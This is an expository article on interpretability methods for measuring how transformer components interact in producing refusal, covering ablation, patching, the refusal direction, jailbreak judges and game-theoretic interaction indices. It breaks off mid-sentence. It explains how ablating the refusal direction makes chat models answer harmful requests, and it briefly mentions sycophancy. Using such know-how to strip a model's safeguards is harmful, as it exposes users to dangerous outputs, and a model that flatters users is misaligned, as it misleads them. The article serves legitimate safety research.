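# Measuring how the components of a language model interact when they suppress disallowed outputs

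## How a model refuses, and how its parts are switched off

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, without anyone writing a rule for refusal, until the model declines roughly what its developers want it to decline. The mechanism that produces refusal ends up spread across many internal parts of the model.

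Researchers look for the parts of a model that contribute to refusal mainly by switching them off. They disable one part, run the model on harmful prompts again and check whether it still refuses. This test can miss parts that contribute to refusal, because the parts often don't work independently. When one is disabled, the model may still refuse because other parts do the same job or take it over. The effect of removing two parts together can therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects. Measuring that difference has become a separate research problem, which researchers study with tools from game theory.

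### The residual stream

Almost all chat models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the prompt, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then uses a fixed formula to turn the logits into probabilities for the next token.

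Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the vector at a given position as a running sum, the residual stream. It equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes the step from one layer to the next as

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $r_l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in that layer, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP. No component overwrites the stream. Even one that erases information does so by adding its negative.

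Researchers can remove parts one at a time because the model adds their outputs together. To see what the model does without one attention head, they drop that head's term from the sum and let the rest of the model run. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, give this additivity as the basis for their study of refusal in four open models.

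Removing a term from the stream has an isolated effect only at the point of removal. Every later component computes its output from the stream, so it now receives a different input and may respond differently. Layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each component uses it, also links the terms, because the size of one contribution affects the scale of all the others. Elhage and colleagues left layer normalization out of their analysis for simplicity, but real models still have it.

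A component here is any part of the model that an experimenter can alter separately, such as an attention head, a whole attention or MLP sublayer, a single neuron, a direction in the residual stream, or a feature that a second network has learned to pick out. The number of components depends on which kind is counted. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, both small models. The models they studied had between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

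### Refusal training and the refusal direction

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. This doesn't take many examples. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 200 of them. The model's refusals rose from 74 to 97 out of 100 harmful test prompts, and from about 4 to about 38 out of 100 harmless ones.

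Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the traditional aim of refusal training as a boundary between full compliance and outright refusal. OpenAI moved away from that aim with GPT-5. Its web page of the same title gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The purpose might be innocent or not, and a general answer may be safe where detailed instructions would not be. Experiments on internal components mostly use open-weight models, whose internals outsiders can alter, and mostly treat refusing and complying as the only two outcomes.

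Much of the current work on those internals starts from a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues, *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction*. Its method is a subtraction. The experimenter runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at the same place each time, averages the recordings within each set and takes the difference:

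$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[x] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[x]$$

Here $x$ is the recorded activation, the stream's value on a given prompt, and $r$ is a direction in the space of possible activations. When Arditi and colleagues removed the part of the activation that lay along $r$, models answered harmful requests they had refused before. When they added $r$ to the stream on harmless prompts, the models refused those prompts. They found this in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters.

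The finding now looks like a first approximation. Later work, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found many directions that can each mediate refusal and a separate one for harmfulness. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. The original finding also leaves open how components interact. Many heads and MLPs contribute to the total amount of $r$ in the stream, and, as Siu and colleagues point out, showing that this total can be suppressed does not identify the components that supply it. To identify them, experimenters have to intervene on the components themselves.

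### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with a neutral value. Let $A(x)$ be the output of a single attention head on a prompt $x$, such as "Tell me how to make a bomb". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives exact definitions of the usual variants. Zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with a vector of zeros, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of prompts, such as a few dozen requests for instructions on making bombs, pies, guns and sandwiches. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other prompt drawn at random from that set, such as a request about sandwiches.

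Zero is not necessarily a normal value for that head, so using it may make the model behave oddly. Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to their usual range, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the set of prompts and preserve whatever the prompts have in common. This makes it easy to underestimate a head's role in refusal. If the set contains only harmful prompts, the head's average output still includes its usual contribution to refusal, so ablating the head will seem to do nothing. The choice of replacement can also greatly change the size of the measured effect. In Li and Janson's test on GPT-2, the best constant replacement did a ninth of the damage that zeros did for the median component.

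### Activation patching

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on a single prompt, which the experimenter picks because it differs from the original in a known way. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on a second prompt, replaces the chosen activation with the saved one, and checks how the output changes. By convention, the prompt that brings out the behaviour is called "clean" and the other "corrupted", so in refusal experiments the harmful prompt is the clean one.

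Denoising patches a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising patches a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour survives. *Refusal mechanisms*, a set of early experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, includes an example of each. The prompts were 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all worded "Tell me how to make a …" so that only the object differed.

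For denoising, the experimenters ran the model on a request about a pie and patched in activations from a harmful run. The model refused but still talked about making a pie, so the patch had apparently carried over the harmfulness without changing the subject. They then patched only the six attention heads with the strongest effect, which produced a hesitant, partial refusal. Doubling those heads' contribution produced a full refusal.

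In the noising experiment, the experimenters gave the model a harmful prompt but replaced the outputs of the same six heads with outputs from a harmless run. The model still refused strongly, as it did when they ablated the heads. So these heads can trigger a refusal, at least with this wording, but the model can also refuse without any of them. Subtracting the direction their outputs shared did suppress refusal, as one would expect if other components were adding to the same direction.

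### Putting a number on refusal

The score that needs the least compute compares two tokens at the start of the answer. *Refusal mechanisms* uses the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", which equals the log-odds between them, $\log \frac{P(\text{Sorry})}{P(\text{Sure})}$. This score needs one pass through the model and no generated text, and it suits the residual stream, where the components' outputs are added together. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This matters when measuring interactions, because two components whose effects add on the logit scale can look as though they reinforce each other on the probability scale.

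The score misses refusals that begin in some other way. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* tracks the log-probability of "I can't", which covers about 88 percent of refusals in its experiments. A bare "I" is a less reliable sign, because it also opens "I'm happy to help", which is how the half-refusal about the pie began. Llama 3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, according to *SDialog* (2025). The method is also less suited to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, because a score taken at one token captures little of what the preceding text contributes. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of one such model and reversed its refusals in 39 percent of cases when they kept the chain of thought fixed, and in 70 percent when they removed it.

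The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses, and researchers often count refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Because this count is yes-or-no, it can miss a component that contributes substantially to refusal without changing any verdict, and attribute the whole effect to another that happened to tip the answer over the threshold. The phrase search can also misclassify answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that responded to a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. The joke counted as a successful attack because it contained no refusal phrase.

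The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Researchers usually use a trained classifier or another language model to judge the responses. Wan and colleagues applied eight evaluators from published studies, including phrase matching, to the same outputs. In one comparison, they tested removing the refusal direction against GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt. On Llama 3, removing the direction had a higher success rate than GCG, by 58 percentage points according to one evaluator and 91 according to another.

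Checks against human labels give no simple correction for judges' errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human votes on 596 completions. Three language-model judges caught between 6 and 65 percent of the harmful ones, while a dedicated classifier caught 97 percent but flagged too many harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), with 6,442 human-verified samples, found that language-model judges were only slightly better than chance on average and that standard judges overstate success. Ablation changes the kind of text a model produces, sometimes into gibberish, and a judge's errors may change with it. If they do, they might not cancel when one score is subtracted from another, as a constant bias would. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) sensibly had two people label 300 completions for compliance, refusal and coherence separately,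 without seeing which condition each came from. Its judge had counted as compliant 5 responses that both raters considered safe, and had made no errors in the opposite direction.

### Components as players in a game

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function that gives the payoff of every group of them. Ablation experiments fit this form. The players are the components under study, which make up the set $N$. A coalition $S$ is the set of components that the experimenter leaves working while ablating the rest of $N$. Its payoff, given by the value function $v(S)$, is the refusal score in that condition, usually averaged over many harmful prompts. The score of the intact model is $v(N)$, and the score with every component in $N$ ablated is $v(\varnothing)$. This last score need not be zero, because parts of the model outside $N$ keep running.

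The damage from removing $S$ is the refusal that the intact model loses:

$$d(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

Both functions depend on the prompts, the score and the kind of ablation, so one model has many value functions. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

Suppose now that $N$ has three components, A, B and C, and that the intact model has a log-odds score of 6. An experimenter removes each component in turn, and the score stays at 6 every time. Each component has a damage of zero. At least three quite different models would give that result:

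| Components working | $v$ if any one is enough | $v$ if any two are enough | $v$ if none of them matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| any two | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| any one | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Single removals fill in the top two rows, which are the same for all the models. Removing A and B together identifies the model that needs two working components, because $d(\{A,B\})$ is 6 for that model and 0 for the others. The experimenter has to remove all three components to distinguish a model in which any one component is enough from one in which none matters.

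For $n$ components, the table has $2^n$ entries. Testing the intact model and then removing each component on its own fills in $n + 1$ of them. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so this gives 235 entries out of roughly $3 \times 10^{70}$.

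## Redundancy and synergy between two components

With only two components, A and B, the table has four entries, and an experimenter can fill in all of them. If the components contribute independently, A adds the same amount to the refusal score whether B is working or not. The pairwise interaction measures how far this fails. It is A's contribution with B working minus A's contribution with B ablated:

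$$I_v(A,B) = [v(AB) - v(B)] - [v(A) - v(\varnothing)] = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v(AB)$ is short for $v(\{A,B\})$. Most experiments start from the intact model and remove things, so they use the damage $d$ and compare the joint damage with the sum of the single ones:

$$I_d(A,B) = d(AB) - d(A) - d(B)$$

When A and B are the only players, $d(A) = v(AB) - v(B)$, $d(B) = v(AB) - v(A)$ and $d(AB) = v(AB) - v(\varnothing)$. Substituting these gives

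$$I_d(A,B) = -v(AB) + v(A) + v(B) - v(\varnothing) = -I_v(A,B)$$

The two formulas measure the same departure from additivity with opposite signs. Three simple structures illustrate what the signs mean. In each, the intact model has a refusal score of 6, and ablating both components lowers it to 0.

| | Either is enough (OR) | Both are needed (AND) | Contributions add |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with A and B working | 6 | 6 | 6 |
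| $v$ with A alone | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| $v$ with B alone | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| $v$ with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $d(A)$ and $d(B)$ | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| $d(AB)$ | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $I_v$ | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| $I_d$ | +6 | −6 | 0 |

Two components are redundant in the OR structure, where either one is enough to produce the refusal. Removing one does no damage, but removing both destroys the refusal, so the joint damage is greater than the sum of the single damages. The components are synergistic in the AND structure, where the refusal needs both. Removing either one destroys the refusal and removing the other does no further damage, so the joint damage is 6, while the single damages add up to 12.

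The two formulas give exactly opposite values only when A and B are the only members of $N$. If $N$ has other members, the formula in $v$ compares conditions in which those members are ablated, and the damage formula compares conditions in which they are working. In the earlier model, any two of the three components are enough. With C ablated, the model needs both A and B, so $I_v$ is +6, which means synergy. With C working, either A or B is enough, so $I_d$ is +6, which means redundancy. Both results are correct, but describing the whole structure requires a further term for the three components together.

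*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three attention heads do most of the copying of that name. Ablating them one at a time lowered the model's margin for the right name, originally 2.57, by a total of 0.30, and ablating all three together lowered it by 0.28. The effects were nearly additive only because backup heads were still available. Including the backups in the ablated set made the effects far from additive.

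### Opposite labels for the same sign

"Redundancy" can mean two kinds of overlap. If A and B overlap in what they achieve, $v(AB)$ is less than the sum of what each achieves alone, which is the OR pattern. If removing A and removing B overlap in what they destroy, $d(AB)$ is less than $d(A) + d(B)$, which is the AND pattern. Several papers use "redundancy" for the AND pattern.

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, studied language models fine-tuned for medicine. They ablated attention heads, then a set of MLP neurons that mattered for exam questions, then both together. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the damage was 5.557 from ablating the heads and 2.071 from ablating the neurons, so additivity predicts 7.628 from ablating both. The measured damage was 5.822, or 1.806 less, which they call "pronounced head–anchor redundancy" ("anchor" is their name for the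 neurons).

The numbers fit AND better. Removing the neurons lowered the score by 2.071 with the heads intact but by only 0.265 with the heads removed, so most of the neurons' effect depended on the heads. A serial dependency would produce this pattern, because the neurons would read what the heads write into the residual stream, and removing the heads would leave them without that input. A score that cannot fall below some floor would also produce it. Shreyas and colleagues describe the result as a single unreplicated measurement. In the other five models, the drop from removing both components was within 0.36 of the sum of the separate drops, above or below.

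Papers in distant fields also use "redundancy" for a joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a model of gene activity in cells. It reports that when two features from the same biological pathway were ablated together, the effect was always smaller than the sum of their single effects, with a median ratio of 0.74 over 20 pairs. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the label to pairs of heads in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. In its most "redundant" pair, the single damages add up to 2.244 and the joint damage is 0.732.

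Neither OR nor AND explains the last pair. In an AND structure, the joint damage equals the larger of the two single damages. For this pair, the larger single damage must have been at least 1.122, half the sum of the two, and the joint damage was smaller than that. Removing the second head therefore undid some of the damage from removing the first.

*Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports an extreme case in the small language model SmolLM2-1.7B. The components were rows of an MLP's output matrix, each of which produces one coordinate of what the MLP writes to the stream. Removing row 161 of layer 7 raised the model's prediction loss by 287.2 percent and removing row 749 raised it by 2.2 percent, but removing both raised it by only 2.1 percent. The researchers suspected a bug, since failing to restore a weight would produce the same result,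 but a second implementation reproduced every value. The paper proposes no mechanism. The two rows point in fairly similar directions, which rules out the simplest version of the idea that row 161 cancels something row 749 writes. In the same layer, removing rows 749 and 227 together did slightly more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on the pair and can't be assumed for a whole layer or model.

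Redundancy can also be mistaken for synergy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies attention heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For two kinds of sycophancy, ablating ten heads together did 1.27 to 1.48 times as much damage as the sum from ablating each head alone. The paper takes this as a sign of "cross-head dependencies", but heads that can stand in for one another would give the same result.

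A reader can compare the damage to suppression from removing both components with the damage from removing each one alone. If the joint damage exceeds the sum of the two single damages, it fits an OR relationship, in which either component is enough for suppression. If it is close to the larger single damage, it fits an AND relationship, in which suppression needs both. If it is below the larger single damage, one removal is offsetting the other.

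### A large interaction between two weak components

DNABERT-2 is a transformer trained to fill in masked stretches of DNA. Tzanakakis and colleagues ran it on 256 windows of the human genome and removed two rows of its ninth layer. Removing one row raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing the other raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, which is 2.0118 more than the sum of the separate increases and about 72 times that sum. A search that ranks components by their individual effects, as most do, would have discarded both rows.

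The excess almost vanished, falling to 0.0528, when they scaled the two rows down to half strength. If the interaction grew in proportion to the suppression of each row, halving both would leave a quarter of it, about 0.50. The measured value is about a tenth of that, so nearly all of the effect appears between half and full removal. Redundancy would explain this if half of one row is enough to perform the task. But removing both rows could also make the model fail at everything, and Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full ablation can do this. The same ambiguity applies to refusal. If removing two components makes a chat model produce gibberish, its refusal score will also fall, and the excess will look like redundancy in refusal.

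A single striking pair could be due to chance, so they also tested whether interactions helped predict new measurements. They measured 118 combinations of two or more removals among ten rows with unusually large activations. They then fitted an additive model, which gave each row a fixed effect, and a pairwise model, which added a term for each of the 45 pairs, and tested both on 20 combinations held out from the fitting. Under full ablation, the additive model explained 58 percent of the variance and the pairwise model 79 percent. At half strength, the models explained 52 and 89 percent, respectively. The pair from layer 9 had the largest interaction term at both strengths, although the fitting data contained no run that removed only those two rows. At half strength, adding up the separately measured effects of single removals did worse than predicting the average every time.

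### The interaction depends on the scale of the score

Suppose that two heads each add 3 to the log-odds of refusal, whatever the other does, and that the log-odds are −2 without either head. The measured interaction then depends on the scale the experimenter uses for the score.

| Heads working | Log-odds | Probability | Refuses (1) or not (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 4 | 0.982 | 1 |
| either one | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
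| neither | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| $I_v$ | 0 | −0.36 | −1 |

The two heads' effects add exactly when measured in log-odds of refusal. They are somewhat redundant when measured in probability, because the first head brings the probability most of the way to 1 and the second then has little effect. On the yes/no score, which counts a probability above one half as a refusal, the heads act as a logical OR, so the model refuses if at least one of them is active.

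On a prompt where the rest of the model contributes 3 less, the log-odds start at −5 and rise to −2 with one head and 1 with both. The heads have not changed, and their interaction on log-odds is still 0, but it is now +0.50 on probability and +1 on the yes/no score, which matches a logical AND. An average of yes/no interactions over many prompts can be near zero because values of +1 and −1 cancel, even though few individual prompts are close to additive.

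*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models answer questions about pictures that contradict what they have learned about the world, focusing on the heads that promote the learned answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating all 21 of these heads flipped many answers, and in 85.5 percent of those cases no single head could flip the answer. Ablating single heads still reduced the logit margin of the learned answer by 0.2 to 1.7, so each head contributed something that nothing else fully replaced, even though the heads appear highly redundant when the only measure is whether the answer flips. In PaliGemma 3B, the share of flipped answers that no single head could flip was only 35.3 percent, and one head accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect.

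Losses and divergences also distort measured interactions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a clean example because its two "components" are pieces of a single vector. It splits each feature's contribution into the part along one axis and the part perpendicular to it, which add up exactly to the whole. Over the top 50 features of Pythia-6.9B, removing the pieces separately raised the prediction loss by 0.686 and 1.545, a total of 2.231, while removing the whole contributions raised it by 1.992.

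KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's token probabilities have moved from the intact model's, can overstate synergy. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two ablations shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, doing both produces four times the divergence of doing one, which is twice the sum of their separate divergences. *Gotta Catch them all* measured damage as KL divergence, so its ratios of 1.27 to 1.48 could come from heads whose effects on the logits add.

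A change of scale can remove some interactions. If removing either component lowers the score, and removing the other as well lowers it further, then some increasing transformation of the score makes the interaction exactly zero. That transformation may be absurd. For the DNABERT-2 pair, it would have to make a rise in loss from 0.0218 to 2.04 no bigger than a rise from 0 to 0.0064. No increasing transformation can remove the interaction in the SmolLM2 pair, because removing row 749 raises the loss of the intact model but lowers it when row 161 is missing, and such a transformation cannot turn a rise into a fall.

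The right scale depends on the question:

- Log-odds suit questions about mechanism. Apart from the final normalization, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so an interaction on this scale suggests that one component changes what the other does or how later components respond to it.
- Probability suits a model that samples its answers, because the average probability of refusing over a set of prompts is the share of refusals to expect.
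- The yes/no score suits a model that always picks its most probable token, and questions about whether a safeguard survives. If the model still refuses after losing either head and complies after losing both, the heads are redundant in a sense that matters to its developer, even if their effects on the log-odds merely add.

When a model still refuses after losing a component, the experimenter cannot tell from the yes/no score alone whether something else replaced that component or the refusal was strong enough without it. Distinguishing the two also requires the log-odds.

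### Shared information and causal redundancy

So far, redundancy has been defined by the effects of removing components. Another tradition defines it by information, so that two heads are redundant if they carry the same information. A pair of heads can be redundant in one sense but not the other. Suppose that heads A and B both encode whether a request is harmful, but later layers read only A. Removing A lowers the refusal score by 6, removing B has no effect, and removing both lowers the score by 6. The interaction is zero, and B does not act as a backup for A. Heads can also back each other up without carrying any information about the prompt. For example, two heads may write the same fixed vector on every prompt, and the model may need at least one of them to refuse.

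Partial information decomposition is the usual formal tool for the second tradition. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose it as a common standard for claims about synergy in AI. It starts from mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, it splits the total into a redundant part that either source provides, a unique part for each source, and a synergistic part available only from both together:

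$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$$

If both sources and the target are copies of the same fair coin flip, the sources carry one bit of information about the target, and it is redundant because either source alone provides it. If the sources are independent fair flips and the target records whether they differ, the one bit is synergistic because neither source alone provides any information about the target, but the two together determine it.

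The left-hand sides can be measured, but three equations can't determine four unknowns, so the researcher has to choose a definition for one of the parts. A common choice sets the redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. Riedl and Rosas note that this is standard for normally distributed variables but may be inappropriate elsewhere, and that the requirements behind some of the alternatives contradict each other. The choice can matter a lot. For example, if the target is the pair of independent coins itself, each coin provides one bit about it and both together provide two. The rule then gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, even though the coins share no information and don't interact.

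Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the size of each attention head's output while a model generated 100 tokens. They applied a version of the decomposition that extends over time to every pair of heads, with the two heads' activity at one step as the sources and their activity at the next step as the target. In several families of models, they found mostly synergistic pairs in the middle layers and mostly redundant ones in the early and late layers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same approach on ten school mathematics questions, mainly with Qwen3-8B, and also found the synergy in the middle layers.

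These scores can be high even when the components don't interact. Zhang and colleagues' published formulas use the smaller-of-two rule. For two independent coins that each keep their value from one step to the next, the formulas give 2 bits of what the researchers call composition and 0 bits of preservation, although neither coin affects the other. The target is also the heads' own next activity, so the scores don't measure anything about the model's answer. The size of a head's output is a poor summary for refusal in particular, because a head that writes strongly along the refusal direction has the same output size as one that writes equally strongly against it.

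Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that ablating heads in order of synergy changed the model's behaviour more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also hurt performance in mathematics more than adding it to random or redundant heads. Zhang and colleagues found the same ordering when they ablated heads in Gemma 3 12B. Riedl and Rosas conclude from the first study that the synergistic core is "causally necessary" for tasks that demand integration. The evidence supports necessity, in that the ranking picks out heads the model needs. It doesn't show that those heads interact, because a group of heads that each matter individually would give the same curves. Neither study compared the damage from ablating several heads at once to the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone, which would be needed to show an interaction.

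Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, borrows the vocabulary of cooperative games but plays a different game. The value of a coalition is the joint entropy of its heads' outputs, a measure of how varied they are over 500 examples, where an output records which tokens the head attended to most. Nobody ablates anything to obtain it. The interaction of two heads then comes out as the mutual information between them:

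$$H_A + H_B - H_{AB} = I(A;B)$$

This has the opposite sign to $I_v$ and to the general formula that Bouchaffra gives beside it. Mutual information is never negative, so every pair gets a positive score. The paper defines a positive score as synergy but interprets it as redundancy when discussing BERT.

The BERT result also does not establish that the first-layer heads are redundant, because unrelated heads could get the same scores. Nearly every pair of heads in that layer scored 6.215, which Bouchaffra takes as uniform redundancy. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest entropy that can be estimated from 500 examples, and a head reaches it when its output is different on every example. When two heads both reach this maximum, so does their joint entropy, and the formula returns 6.215 even if the heads are unrelated. Bouchaffra also pruned GPT-2 using scores built from these quantities.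 Removing the lowest-scoring fifth of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing a random fifth raised it to about 38.0. Like the other ablations, this tests a ranking of individual heads.

When an experiment intervenes on components, the choice of replacement can also let correlations between them affect the result. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) analyses a method that fills in a missing input with what the remaining inputs predict about it. It shows that correlated inputs then produce their own interactions, called redundant, which Shapley-type interaction indices cannot distinguish from synergistic ones. The paper is about a model's inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to heads. Suppose that two heads always write the same value, 3 on harmful prompts and −3 on harmless ones, in equal numbers, and that the refusal score is their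 sum. On a harmful prompt, replacing one head with zero, which is also its average, reduces the score from 6 to 3, and replacing both reduces it to 0, so the heads are additive. If the experimenter instead predicts the missing head's value from the other head, the score stays at 6 with either head missing, and the same two heads form a perfect OR. To learn what the model itself can do without a head, the experimenter needs a replacement that doesn't depend on the remaining heads.

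## Harsanyi dividends and Shapley interaction indices

If any two of three components, A, B and C, are enough for refusal, then whether A and B are synergistic or redundant depends on C. A full description therefore needs a further term for all three together. The economist John Harsanyi used such a term in a 1963 paper on bargaining, and game theorists now call it the Harsanyi dividend.

### Splitting a score into dividends

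The dividend $m(S)$ of a set of components is the part of its score that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. With every component ablated, the score is $v(\varnothing)$, so $m(\varnothing) = v(\varnothing)$. Component A then adds $m(A) = v(A) - v(\varnothing)$. To get the dividend of A and B together, subtract everything already counted from $v(AB)$:

$$m(AB) = v(AB) - m(A) - m(B) - m(\varnothing) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

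This is the pairwise interaction $I_v$. Repeating the subtraction for larger sets gives an alternating sum over all the subsets of $S$:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The dividends add back up to the scores:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

To check this, replace each $m(T)$ on the right by its definition and count how often the score of one particular subset $L$ appears. It appears once for every set $T$ that contains $L$ and lies inside $S$, with a plus sign if $T$ has an even number of members beyond those of $L$ and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If $S$ has $k$ more members than $L$, there are $\binom{k}{j}$ such sets with $j$ extra members, so the coefficient of $v(L)$ is

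$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{k}{j} (-1)^j = (1-1)^k$$

This is 0 whenever $k$ is at least 1. Only $L = S$ remains, with a coefficient of 1.

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) also proves that no other set of numbers adds up in this way. The score of the empty set determines $m(\varnothing)$, the scores of single components then determine their dividends, and the same holds for pairs and each larger size in turn. The $2^n$ dividends therefore contain the same information as the $2^n$ scores.

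The three models from the first section illustrate dividends. Their scores are divided by 6 here, so that each model scores 1 when intact and 0 when all three components are ablated.

| Dividend | Any one is enough | Any two are enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| each single component | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| each pair | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| total, counting three singles and three pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

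The third column is new. The earlier comparison had a model in which no component mattered, and all its dividends except $m(\varnothing)$ are zero.

The triple has a dividend of −2 because the three pairs have a dividend of 1 each, which makes 3 in total, but the intact model scores only 1. The −2 corrects this excess and does not mean that the three components work against refusal when they are together.

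Ren and colleagues interpret each dividend $m(S)$ as an AND relationship, because it enters the score only when every member of $S$ is present. Their players are parts of a network's input. In "sit down and take it easy", for example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly contribute the meaning "calm down". Most work that applies these tools to language models also uses words or tokens as players. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution* finds that models that generate text from left to right tend to combine two tokens less additively when they belong to the same idiom. The same formulas apply when the players are attention heads.

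Any table of scores has dividends, whatever produced it, so interpreting them as AND relationships that the network computes requires separate evidence. Li and Zhang (2023) acknowledge in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that a dividend could be "just a mathematical transformation". Dividends also depend on what replaces an absent player. Ren and colleagues tune the replacement values to leave fewer large dividends, so a network's apparent simplicity is partly a result of the experimenter's choices.

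### Sharing dividends among components

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ among individual players. For a language model, the method starts with all components ablated and restores them one at a time in random order. A component's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that component is restored.

Dividends make this average easy to work out. When a component returns, the score changes by the dividends of the sets that it completes. The whole dividend of a set $S$ therefore arrives with the last member of $S$ to return. In a random order, each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each receives an equal share:

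$$\phi_A = \sum_{S \ni A} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

If any one component is enough for the model to refuse, A receives 1 from its own dividend, −1/2 from each of its two pairs and 1/3 from the triple, for a total of 1/3. If any two are enough, A receives 0 from its own dividend, 1/2 from each pair and −2/3 from the triple, which also totals 1/3. If all three are needed, the only nonzero dividend is the triple's, which is 1, and A receives a third of it. Ranking components by Shapley value therefore can't distinguish these models, although one keeps refusing after losing any two components and another stops after losing one.

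The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two components that have the same effect in every coalition receive the same value.
- Dummy: a component that never changes the score receives zero.
- Linearity: the values for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their values.

Linearity is useful for studying refusal because experimenters usually average the score over many prompts. They get the same Shapley value whether they average the scores first or compute a value for each prompt and then average those.

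### Three indices for pairs and larger sets

With $n$ components, A and B have a separate interaction for each of the $2^{n-2}$ sets of other components that might be working. If $T$ is the set that is working, the interaction is

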